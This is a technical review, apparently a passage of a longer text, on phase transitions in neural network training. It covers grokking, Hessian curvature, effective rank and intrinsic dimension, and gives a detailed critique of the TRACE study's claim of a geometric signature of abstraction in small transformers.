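# Phase transitions in neural network training: curvature collapse, dimension and the shift from memorisation to abstraction

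## Curvature, dimension and the meaning of a phase transition

Some researchers hold that a neural network in training can pass abruptly from memorising its data to representing the structure behind them. In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) proposed that this shift is marked by a collapse in the curvature of the network's loss while the dimension of its internal representations levels off. They saw this pattern in three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on artificial sentences, and called it "a universal geometric signature of abstraction emergence". The claim needs careful assessment because "curvature", "dimension" and "phase transition" each have several meanings in the literature, and evidence that uses one meaning often does not support a claim that uses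 another.

### Training, memorisation and grokking

A neural network uses many adjustable weights to turn an input into an output. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Many training runs add weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

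A network with a low training loss may still fail on new examples, so researchers keep some examples out of training and test on those. Memorisation is fitting the training examples in a way that does not carry over to unseen ones, whereas generalisation is doing well on both. Abstraction, a stronger but vaguer notion, means representing a category, role or rule independently of the particular inputs that express it. For Aljaafari and colleagues, a network shows abstraction by recognising a semantic role whichever noun fills it. A network might generalise without abstraction, for example by treating a new sentence like the most similar training sentence, so a rise in test accuracy alone is not evidence of abstraction.

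Clock arithmetic provides a clear example of memorisation followed by generalisation. In addition modulo 97, sums wrap round at 97, so 90 + 10 = 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 of them for training and the other 7,527 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 5 lies between 4 and 6. A lookup table of the training pairs would score 100% on the training set and about 1% on the test set.

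Small networks often behave like that lookup table for a long time before they get the rest of the table right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen half barely moved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The delay depends heavily on the set-up. On a related task, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together and grokking does not occur.

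In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens during the wait by taking apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) at five different frequencies w. Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could delete those frequencies from the outputs, or delete everything else, and measure how much the network's performance depended on the circle at each stage. The network memorised until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The circular mechanism then formed until epoch 9,400, while training and test loss both stayed flat. In the last stage, up to epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised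 solution and test loss suddenly fell. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise divides the process into one memorisation phase and two generalisation phases. A gradual change therefore underlies the most famous sudden jump in this field, at least in the task where researchers understand it best.

### The Hessian and how to measure it

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights. The Hessian describes how that slope changes as the weights move. For a network with N weights it is an N × N matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to weights i and j. For a small change δ in the weights,

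L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and H for the Hessian. The matrix has N special directions, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. A large positive eigenvalue means that the loss climbs steeply on both sides, as in a narrow valley. An eigenvalue near zero means flat ground. A negative one means that the ground curves downwards, and a point with zero gradient and eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle, like a mountain pass.

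Two common summaries of the Hessian are sharpness, which is its largest eigenvalue, and the trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. The trace can fall while sharpness stays the same if a thousand mildly curved directions flatten out and the most sharply curved one does not. Negative eigenvalues also subtract from the trace, so a saddle with eigenvalues 5 and −5 has the same trace as a flat region. "Curvature collapse" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which measure fell. Rescaling a network's neurons can also change both measures without changing any output, a problem that relative flatness, another measure, is meant to avoid. Other measures of the loss landscape can also disagree with the Hessian. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that late in the training of a small language model, the trace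 kept rising after the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is near a solution, had mostly levelled off.

Nobody computes the full Hessian for a sizeable network. Even the modest image classifier in *Hessian Surgery* (2026), with about 23 million weights, would have a Hessian of some 530 trillion entries. But one can compute the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v by taking the gradient, forming its dot product with v, and differentiating again: Hv = ∇(∇L·v). This takes two backward passes through the network and about as much memory as an ordinary gradient. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used a cruder method that suits very large models. They shift the weights slightly forwards and backwards along v, compute the gradient at both points, and divide the difference by the distance between them. This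 made the calculation feasible for language models of up to 100 billion parameters. The error depends on numerical precision, and is typically of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training.

These products make the trace easy to estimate. If the coordinates of v are random, uncorrelated, and have mean zero and variance one, the expected value of vᵀHv is exactly the trace, because the cross terms average to zero. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this method, Hutchinson's estimator, on its checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training).

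The Lanczos method is the standard tool for estimating individual eigenvalues. It starts from a random unit vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, and records how much of the result lies along the vectors it already has. It then removes that part, rescales the remainder to length one and repeats the process. After m rounds, the recorded numbers fill a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian. Rounding errors can produce spurious copies called ghost eigenvalues, and *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a version that guards against them by comparing each new vector with every earlier one. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains how averaging over several random starts gives an estimate of the whole distribution of eigenvalues.

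The choice of method affects what a reported number means. Aljaafari and colleagues define the trace as a sum over all N eigenvalues but describe computing only the K largest, using the Lanczos method. If their trace is the sum of only those K, it leaves out the many smaller eigenvalues.

### Curvature over weights and curvature over inputs

Some papers on "loss curvature" and memorisation use a different matrix. They hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss twice with respect to the input, for example the pixels of an image. This gives one Hessian per example, which measures how sensitive the network is around that example.

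Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, ranked ImageNet training images by the trace of this input Hessian. Images with low curvature were typical of their class, while those with high curvature were rare or difficult images that a network has to memorise. They compared curvature with a formal memorisation score for a single example, defined as the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Estimating that score directly requires training thousands of networks, whereas curvature requires only one. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) instead uses the trace of the squared input Hessian, so that negative eigenvalues cannot cancel positive ones. In image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free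 Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that input curvature peaks when memorisation is already high, so the peak is a poor guide to when memorisation begins.

High curvature over weights can be associated with less memorisation. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) used an approximation to the full curvature matrix to split the weight matrices of trained models into directions of high and low curvature. Many examples shared the directions with high average curvature. Suppressing the low-curvature directions reduced the recitation of memorised text, apparently because a direction can be flat for the data as a whole and steep for only a few examples. High curvature around an input is therefore a sign of memorisation, while high curvature along a weight direction may be a sign of a mechanism that many examples use. Results about input curvature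 cannot support claims about weight curvature, and it is far from obvious that a fall in total weight curvature means less memorisation.

### Effective rank

Total curvature leaves open how many directions carry it. Effective rank answers that. Divide the absolute value of each eigenvalue by the sum of the absolute values, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to one, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

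The sum in the exponent is the entropy of the shares. A Hessian with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has a trace of 10 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is about 0.325 and its effective rank about 1.38, which is close to 1 because most of the curvature lies in one direction. With eigenvalues 5 and 5, the trace is again 10 but the effective rank is 2. With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, the trace is a tenth of the first Hessian's but the effective rank is the same. A landscape can therefore become flatter without its curvature becoming more concentrated, and the reverse is also possible.

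It is also unclear whether a rise or a fall in the effective rank of the Hessian should count as progress. Aljaafari and colleagues associate low effective rank with abstraction and high effective rank with memorisation, yet their curvature complexity score, built from trace and effective rank, associates flat, evenly spread curvature with abstraction. These interpretations of the spectrum's shape conflict, because evenly spread curvature means a high effective rank.

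The same formula applies to representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. The eigenvalues then come from the covariance matrix, and each is the variance along one direction. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses such a measure, which is low when the representations are concentrated in a few directions and high when they are spread out. Some researchers instead apply the formula to the singular values of the data matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.75, while their squares, 9 and 1, give 1.38 again.

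In real models the gap can be enormous. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the effective rank of a middle layer with 1,024 coordinates in a small open language model and got 120 from the singular values but 1.06 from the covariance eigenvalues, because one direction carried 99.5% of the variance. The rank of representations also has no fixed relation to the quality of what a network has learned. When Wang trained the model repeatedly on just eight examples, which strongly encourages memorisation, loss on unseen text ended 75% above that of a healthy run, and the covariance effective rank at the last layer was nearly double (329 against 175). A high learning rate also damaged the model, but the change in that statistic was within the noise.

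### Intrinsic dimension

Effective rank counts the directions that a cloud of points occupies as a whole, while intrinsic dimension counts the independent directions in which the points vary locally. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 because they vary equally in two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a point on the circle can only move forwards or backwards. This distinction matters for networks that do arithmetic on circles.

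*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the usual estimator. TwoNN measures the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points lie evenly over a patch of dimension d, the chance that the ratio exceeds a given μ is μ⁻ᵈ, whatever the density of the points. On a line, r₂ is more than twice r₁ in half of cases, but in ten dimensions this happens in only one case in 1,024, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. Facco and colleagues estimate d as the slope of a line through the sorted ratios. Aljaafari and colleagues use the equivalent likelihood form, one divided by the average of log μ.

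On 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, the method estimated a dimension of 2.01. It is less stable when there are a few outliers. For a heavy-tailed cloud of points in 20 dimensions, Facco and colleagues first got 6.05, then 22.16 after dropping the tenth of the points with the largest ratios. The averaging formula in TRACE does not include this step. The estimate also depends on sample size, because with more points the neighbours are closer together and small noise starts to count as extra dimensions. A plateau in the estimated dimension during training is convincing only if the number of points stays the same throughout, and preferably if the plateau also appears with a different number of points.

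Another problem is that Aljaafari and colleagues average the dimension over all layers, and this average could stay level while the dimension rises in one layer and falls in another. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that dimension in trained language models peaks at particular layers. That peak roughly separates layers whose representations do poorly on tests of syntax and meaning from layers whose representations do fairly well.

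### What makes a change a phase transition

"Phase transition" has a strict meaning in physics, which Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain plainly to students of neural networks in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. A phase transition requires a control parameter, such as temperature, that an experimenter can vary, and an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases. For a magnet, the order parameter is the overall magnetisation.

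In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero once the control parameter passes a critical value. In the textbook model, the system settles at the value m of the order parameter that minimises S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive. The minimum is at m = 0 while r is positive, and splits into two, at ±√(−r/u), when r turns negative. At the transition, the curvature of S at m = 0 vanishes and fluctuations grow, which gives some warning. This is another kind of curvature, taken over the order parameter, and a fall in the Hessian of the training loss is not evidence that it is vanishing unless someone derives a connection between the two.

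In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps. Two stable states coexist, and the system switches when the second becomes the more stable, possibly without warning. Coexistence also allows hysteresis. The system can stay in its old state past the transition point, as water can stay liquid below freezing, so the jump happens at one value of the control parameter when it is rising and at another when it is falling. One could test a network for hysteresis by raising the weight decay, for example, until the network generalises, then lowering it and recording where it stops generalising.

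Every such curve is smooth in a finite system, and a true phase transition becomes singular only in the limit of infinite system size. A rapid change that stays smooth even in that limit is a crossover. A steep curve from a single network is therefore not enough to distinguish a transition from a crossover.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. The modulus p was the system size, and the share of pairs in the training set was the control parameter. As the order parameter, they compared the variance in the top five directions of the representations with the variance in all the others. They trained 50 networks at each setting. The change became steeper as p grew, and the curves of a standard statistic for different sizes crossed at nearly the same training share, about 0.4. Fluctuations between networks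 kept growing with size, whereas in a crossover they would have levelled off. This is good evidence against a smooth crossover, although Bi and colleagues tested only one simple model of a crossover and kept the width of the network fixed. They could not settle whether the transition is first or second order. They also varied the amount of data and measured networks late in training, so a transition in this sense does not imply a sudden event at some training step.

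Most machine learning papers use "phase transition" more loosely. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, apply the term to a point in training around which a network's properties shift substantially. In one of their image classifiers, a tiny change to the weights before roughly step 2,500 led training to a different solution, while a later change had far less effect. This result involves no control parameter other than time and no comparison across system sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) borrows the physics terms "order parameter" and "critical threshold", but using them does not establish that a transition in the physicists' sense occurred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a reasonable middle course, which is to name a statistic that separates the memorising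 regime from the rule-learning one, tie it to the mechanism, and prefer a statistic that changes before test accuracy does.

A claim to a phase transition in the full sense should meet these conditions:

- It names a control parameter and an order parameter, and the order parameter is something other than the test score.
- The change sharpens as the system grows.
- Evidence on the order of the transition, such as a jump with coexisting states and hysteresis, or a continuous onset with growing fluctuations, supports whatever order the claim assigns.

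The looser claim, that a network shifts abruptly from memorisation to abstraction and that geometry marks the shift, does not require infinite limits. It still needs a stated measure of curvature over the weights, a change that is fast compared with the rest of training, and a test of abstraction that does not rely on the geometry. Coincidence in time is not enough, because much changes early in training and any two curves that bend then will appear to mark the same event. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish a cause. Establishing one would require changing the curvature and seeing whether abstraction follows.

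## Small language models trained on synthetic sentences

Grammar, meaning and word frequency are hard to separate in natural text, so Aljaafari and colleagues tested their claim on an artificial language. Their generator, ABSynth, builds each sentence from an event template, so they know each word's role in advance. They trained three small transformers on these sentences, measured curvature and dimension every 500 steps, and looked for the point at which memorisation gave way to abstraction. The curves are fairly consistent, but the evidence that they mark abstraction is much weaker.

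### The corpus and the models

The templates are semantic frames, a concept from linguistics for a type of event and its participants. For example, a transfer involves an agent, an action and a theme (the thing transferred). ABSynth picks a frame, chooses a word for each slot and arranges the words in an English-like order. The words are labels, so a simple transfer sentence is "noun2 verb3 noun5", and a longer sentence about creating something is "noun1 verb2 noun4 prep3 noun7". About 55% of sentences are simple, 35% are of medium complexity and 10% are complex.

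The study's corpus, ABSynth25K, has 25,000 sentences, with 80% for training and the rest split equally between validation and testing. Its vocabulary has 9,000 words, including 2,780 nouns, 1,388 adjectives and 694 transitive verbs. As in natural languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. The generator is also designed to make some words tend to occur together and to control how uncertain the word at each position is. The targets are 0.5 to 1.5 bits where grammar largely determines the word, 1.5 to 3 bits where meaning constrains it, and 3 to 4.5 bits for optional extras such as adverbs. Three bits is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words.

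The models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each word from the words before it. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The last two columns of the table give the models' scores after the reported transition. Exact match is the share of outputs that are identical to the target. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next word, expressed as a number of equally likely choices.

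| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Feed-forward width | Exact match | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| Medium | 2 | 96 | 3 | 384 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Large | 3 | 128 | 4 | 512 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

Aljaafari and colleagues trained every model for 500 passes through the data in batches of 128 sentences, or about 156 steps per pass and 78,000 steps in all. They chose to train for far longer than the usual rule of thumb for models of this size, partly to see whether grokking would occur. They ran each experiment at least five times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

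Five seeds is respectable for a study like this, but averaging the runs is a poor way to show that a change is abrupt. If each run jumps at a different step, the average climbs gradually, and a spike that occurs in only one run shrinks to a fifth of its height in the average. Aljaafari and colleagues do not report how much the timing of the transition varied between seeds.

The final perplexity of 1.07 is puzzlingly low. It is equivalent to less than 0.1 bits per word, while even the most predictable positions in the corpus should carry at least 0.5 bits, so no model could do this well on new sentences if the corpus met its design targets. The corpus may be more predictable than intended, or the average may include the padding that fills short sentences up to 16 positions, though padding would hardly explain why 98% of outputs match exactly. Aljaafari and colleagues do not say which split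 they used, so the scores may also come from sentences in the training set. In that case, the finished models had memorised much of their corpus, long after they had supposedly moved away from memorisation. The study does not plot training loss against loss on unseen sentences, which would have helped to settle this.

### The course of training

In all three models, the curvature score peaks early and then falls, while intrinsic dimension, averaged over the layers, rises and then levels off. Aljaafari and colleagues place the transition where the two curves cross. In the large model this happens near step 5,000, after about 32 passes through the data. Curvature drops quickly there, and the dimension settles at a relatively high value. In the small model the curves are noisier, the dimension settles lower and the crossing comes after step 30,000, or about 190 passes. The medium model follows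 a similar course, but its curvature spikes throughout training. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret the spikes as further reorganisations of the network, which they consider unstable because of its limited capacity.

The initial prediction was that brief spikes in curvature would mark the transition, while dimension rose and levelled off, linguistic accuracy surged and mutual information dropped. In the results, a fall in curvature marks the transition and later spikes mark further reorganisation. If both rises and falls count as signs of restructuring, it is hard to think of a pattern of curvature that would count against the claim.

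Aljaafari and colleagues also ran two ablations, which remove part of a network to see whether an effect depends on it. Without feed-forward blocks, curvature became more volatile, especially in the small and medium models, but its spikes were lower and the transition happened at nearly the same time. With a single attention head, the medium and large models had more frequent but lower spikes, while the small model reached a lower dimension and made its transition later. The general pattern persisted in every case. They conclude that abstraction may be "an inherent property of transformer-based optimisation".

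This robustness may only mean that curvature falls and dimension rises whenever a small transformer trains on any data. The ablation results cover only curvature and dimension, so it is unclear whether the altered networks formed the same linguistic categories as the originals. A more useful control would be a corpus with nothing to abstract, such as the same sentences with the words in each shuffled once and then kept in that order. A model could learn which words are common and which occur together in such a corpus, but it could lower its loss further only by memorising the sentences. If curvature and dimension followed the same curves there, those curves could not be a signature of abstraction. The experiment would take little compute, since the large model trains in 34 minutes on one graphics card, or 139 minutes with all the measurements switched on.

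Mutual information gave no usable signal. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Aljaafari and colleagues estimated it between the input and each layer, and between neighbouring layers. If abstraction discards surface detail, the information a layer keeps about the exact input should fall. For the estimate at each step they examined, they trained a separate small network for 200 iterations. The medium model showed a dip near its transition, and the large model showed dips between most pairs of layers. But the estimates were so noisy that the researchers dropped the measure from their main results. Their conclusion still lists information-theoretic signals among those that shift together, which their data do not support.

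The models' accuracy rose quickly and then held steady, while measurements of their internal representations kept changing long afterwards. Any word of the right category counted as correct, so a model that predicted "noun7" in place of "noun3" still scored. Aljaafari and colleagues infer a first stage in which surface statistics are enough to produce acceptable outputs, and a second in which deeper abstraction forms inside the network.

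This inference is open to doubt, because choosing a suitable kind of word for a slot, whichever particular word it is, comes close to Aljaafari and colleagues' own definition of abstraction. If this counts as abstraction, the models had a good deal of it before the curvature transition. Withholding some combinations from training would help decide the question. Certain nouns could appear only as agents during training, and a test could then check whether the model handles them as patients (the participants that an action affects). ABSynth would make this easy to arrange. Aljaafari and colleagues do say that they use "compositional emergence" to mean structured internal representations, not success on new combinations of this kind.

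### What the probes detect

The internal evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that take a layer's representations and predict which categories are present. Aljaafari and colleagues trained one probe per layer for parts of speech and another for semantic roles such as agent, patient and location. In the large model, the first-layer probes give mostly stable readings. The second-layer probes become less confident near the point where curvature and dimension cross, and the third-layer probes become more confident at about the same time. The researchers describe this as a hand-off between layers, which is a reasonable guess, but the result falls well short of the surge in linguistic alignment they had predicted.

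A more serious problem is that the agent probe's published scores are the same as those of a probe that ignored the network and always answered "yes". Of the 279,984 examples in the probe data, 268,576 (95.9%) contain an agent. The agent probe finds all of them, and 95.9% of its positive answers are correct.

The patient role is a better test because only 54% of examples contain one. A probe that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score (a combination of the share of patients found and the share of positive answers that are correct) of 0.701. The trained probe scored 0.687, 0.713 and 0.707 in the three layers. Its positive answers were correct 58% to 66% of the time, somewhat more often than the 54% expected by chance, so it did detect some information about the role. This is still weak evidence for the role that comes closest to testing what the study means by abstraction.

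Many of the role labels are hard to tell apart from word classes. Aljaafari and colleagues derived both sets of labels automatically from the names of the words. The "relation" role and the preposition class have the same number of examples, 115,264, and the same probe scores at every layer. The patient role occurs exactly as often as transitive verbs, so a probe for patients may only need to detect that the sentence contains a transitive verb. To support the claim, the probe would have to identify the role across different kinds of words.

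Some of the scores improve with depth. In the large model, the probe on the first layer finds 31.5% of locations and 38.7% of relations, while the probe on the second layer finds 64.1% and 85.6%, with little loss of precision. Deeper layers evidently make more of a sentence's content available to a simple classifier. These scores come from a trained model, so they do not show when during training the improvement occurred.

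Aljaafari and colleagues use average probe confidence to judge timing. The average covers all examples, whether or not they contain the category in question, so rising confidence can mean more false alarms. They also fitted the probes to the fully trained model's representations, so a low reading at an earlier checkpoint could mean either that the information was absent or that the network stored it in a form the probe was not fitted to detect.

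As a control, they trained probes on networks with random weights and reported near-zero performance in every category. They take this as proof that training creates the linguistic structure. But every example contains a noun, so a properly trained probe could get every noun example right by always answering "yes", even if the representations were noise. The near-zero result for nouns suggests that something went wrong with the control.

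### The curvature complexity score

The curvature in these results is neither sharpness nor the plain Hessian trace. Aljaafari and colleagues devised a score that combines the trace with the effective rank of the Hessian:

C(H) = Tr(H) / √r_eff.

Suppose the trace is 10. If it comes from a single nonzero eigenvalue, the effective rank is 1 and C = 10. If it comes from ten equal eigenvalues, the effective rank is 10 and C = 10/√10, or about 3.2. Concentrating the same curvature in fewer directions therefore raises the score, even though Aljaafari and colleagues associate abstraction with both a low effective rank and a low score.

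This leads to contradictory interpretations. For example, a network might start with ten equal eigenvalues that add up to 10 and later have a single eigenvalue of 5. Its trace would have halved and its effective rank would have dropped from 10 to 1. Aljaafari and colleagues would count each change as progress towards abstraction, yet the score would have risen from 3.2 to 5, which by their account indicates sharper curvature and possibly memorisation. Their main plots show only the combined score, so a reader cannot tell how much of the collapse came from the trace and how much from a change in the shape of the spectrum. Separate curves for the trace and effective rank would have been more informative.

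Negative eigenvalues also complicate the score, because the effective rank uses absolute values but the trace keeps the signs. A saddle whose positive and negative eigenvalues cancel therefore scores zero, the same as a perfectly flat region.

The number of eigenvalues matters even more. Aljaafari and colleagues computed only the top K and do not say what K was. *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a later paper on their software toolkit, sets K to ten in an example configuration. If they also used ten in the original study, the effective rank must lie between 1 and 10, and its square root between 1 and 3.2. Any fall in the score by more than a factor of 3.2 must then involve a fall in the sum of those ten eigenvalues. The score would mostly measure the sharpest few directions.

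The sharpest directions can flatten while total curvature grows. For example, a network might have ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The top ten add up to 10, and the full trace is 110. If the ten large eigenvalues fall to 0.1 and the small ones rise to 0.0015, the sum of the top ten drops by 90%, to 1, but the full trace rises to 151.

These numbers are invented, but real spectra also combine a few large eigenvalues with many small ones. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) examined an image classifier with 28 million weights and found roughly one large eigenvalue for each class of image, separate from a bulk centred on zero. Some eigenvalues were negative even after hundreds of passes through the data. If language models have roughly one large eigenvalue per possible output, a model with a 9,000-word vocabulary could have thousands,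 and ten would be a small sample. Estimating the whole trace would also have been practical. *PyHessian* (2019) describes a software package that does this with Hutchinson's estimator.

### Why the crossing point dates nothing

The study dates the transition to the training step at which curvature and intrinsic dimension cross. The two have different units, so that step depends on how each is scaled, even if curvature is measured perfectly.

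The invented figures below illustrate this. The third column gives a curvature score for a loss averaged over the examples in a batch. The fourth gives the same score in units ten times as large. The fifth gives the score when the experimenter sums the losses of 128 examples instead of averaging them, which multiplies every eigenvalue by 128 and changes nothing else about the network.

| Step | Intrinsic dimension | Curvature score | Score in units of ten | Score with summed loss |
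|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 10 | 12,800 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 10,240 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 40 | 4 | 5,120 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 20 | 2 | 2,560 |
| 20,000 | 18 | 10 | 1 | 1,280 |
| 40,000 | 18 | 5 | 0.5 | 640 |

The curves cross between steps 10,000 and 20,000 with the original score, at step 2,000 in units of ten, and never with the summed loss. The network is the same in all three cases, so the crossing cannot be an event in its training.

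Plotting each curve on its own axis does not help. If the axes are fitted to the data, each curve spans the full height of the frame, so a falling curve will nearly always cross a rising one. The appearance of the crossing in all three model sizes and both ablations is therefore not additional evidence, though Aljaafari and colleagues consider it important.

The comparison between model sizes is also less reliable because the crossing depends on the height of the dimension plateau. If every dimension in the table were halved, so that the plateau was 9 instead of 18, and the curvature score stayed the same, the crossing would move to somewhere between steps 20,000 and 40,000, even though neither curve had changed its timing. The small model in the study settles at a lower dimension than the large one, so its lower plateau could account for some of its apparent delay, from step 5,000 to beyond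 step 30,000.

A better way to date the change would be to use the training step at which curvature has fallen halfway from its peak to its final level, because multiplying the whole curve by a constant does not move that step. The change in dimension could be dated in the same way, by the step at which it has made half of its rise. Comparing the two dates in each run, across all the seeds, would show whether curvature and dimension change together or whether one leads the other. Either could count as a marker of abstraction only after its date was compared with one from a sound test of abstraction.

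### What remains of the claim

Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their synthetic corpus lacks the ambiguity and richness of natural language. Probes show what a representation contains, which may differ from what the network uses to make predictions. Their correlations do not establish cause or show how much each factor contributes.

Some findings hold despite the objections. In small transformers trained on one synthetic language, a measure of curvature, probably dominated by the sharpest directions, peaks early and then falls, while average intrinsic dimension rises and levels off. This happens in three sizes of model, and also in models without feed-forward blocks or with only one attention head. The models' outputs settle early while their representations keep changing. This contrast does not depend on the curvature score or the crossing point, though it depends partly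 on the probes. It is a good reason to measure what happens inside networks as well as their accuracy.

This evidence is far too limited to establish a "universal" signature of abstraction. The three models share an architecture, a corpus and a training recipe, and no experiment separates abstraction from the ordinary effects of training. Step size and a network's growing confidence in its predictions can both lower curvature, whether or not the network has formed any abstraction. The same researchers, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, have since moved away from sudden change as a general account. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, they found that the mechanisms for semantic roles in larger language models develop gradually.

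### The toolkit and a second look at the curves

Aljaafari and colleagues presented the TRACE toolkit at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. It lets other researchers include the original study's measurements in a training run with a few lines of code. It also adds ways to track the curvature of attention and feed-forward components separately, measure how closely the gradient lines up with the most sharply curved directions, and estimate dimension by a second method.

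Its demonstration uses a model with two layers and three attention heads, the same shape as the medium model in the original study. The trace peaks early and then declines, with isolated spikes later, including one near step 55,000. This agrees with the earlier results. But Aljaafari and colleagues add that this pattern is "common in randomly initialised networks", which supports the suspicion that an early peak and decline is a normal feature of training.

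The dimension starts at 18 at step 500, drops to 12 by step 2,000, climbs to 25 by step 10,000 and stands at 23 at step 25,000. It then swings between about 17 and 25. This differs from the original hypothesis, which was that the dimension would start low, rise, and then stabilise or decline. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the early fall as compression and the later swings as active restructuring. They may be right, but even a model of the same shape does not reliably produce the rise and plateau. They also note that jumps in dimension tend to coincide with drops in the trace. This is more useful than a crossing point, because the timing of a jump does not depend on the units.

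The probes in the demonstration suggest that the model learns the core roles of agent, action and patient early, and roles such as location later. In the model's outputs, however, patient is among the slower roles to converge. If agents are as common in this corpus as in ABSynth25K, they may appear early in the probes more because they are frequent than because of their place in the structure of the sentence.

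It is also unclear which run produced the curves. One description gives 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.001 and 70,000 steps. Another gives 25,000 sentences, 500 passes and a learning rate of 0.0001. The worked example specifies 30 passes through 25,000 sentences, which would take fewer than 6,000 steps and so could not include a spike near step 55,000. These differences matter because a tenfold change in learning rate can alter curvature considerably.

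The toolkit can compare the loss landscape on training data with the landscape on validation data, which bears directly on the gap in the original study. Aljaafari and colleagues list this comparison as a way to detect memorisation, but they report no results from it in their demonstration.

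## Grokking experiments that measure geometry around the delayed jump

In the synthetic-language experiments, curvature, dimension and accuracy all changed early in training, which made it hard to tell which changed first. In grokking, generalisation comes well after memorisation, so a geometric change that occurs between the two is easy to place in the sequence. Unseen examples also test generalisation directly.

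The long delay also makes it harder to tell whether a signal predicts grokking, because almost anything that changes after memorisation will change before generalisation. A signal that always appeared 500 steps after a network had fitted its training data would precede grokking in every run, but it would appear just as reliably in networks that never generalise. Appearing before the jump is therefore weak evidence that a signal is useful for predicting it. A useful signal would also be absent in networks that never generalise, or its timing would track the timing of the jump.

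Much of the evidence comes from a 2026 series of single-author papers by Yongzhong Xu. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of each operation's table for training. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² all grokked, on average between steps 1,900 and 3,400. The operations a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab did not grok within 200,000 steps, which makes them useful comparisons. However, Xu says only that their test accuracy stayed at or below 78%, so these models may have done more than memorise. The single-task experiments take about nine hours on one Apple computer, so other researchers could check them without much hardware.

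### The path through weight space

Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the grokking runs, a single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in the weights over training. Xu concludes that training follows an almost one-dimensional path. This is the dimension of the path through weight space, which has no direct connection to the dimension of a network's representations.

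Xu found the real paths 5 to 20 standard deviations more concentrated than random walks, so the effect is genuine. The percentage alone is less striking, because a random walk in a space of very many dimensions also puts about 61% of its variance (6/π²) along one direction, since each position is close to the last.

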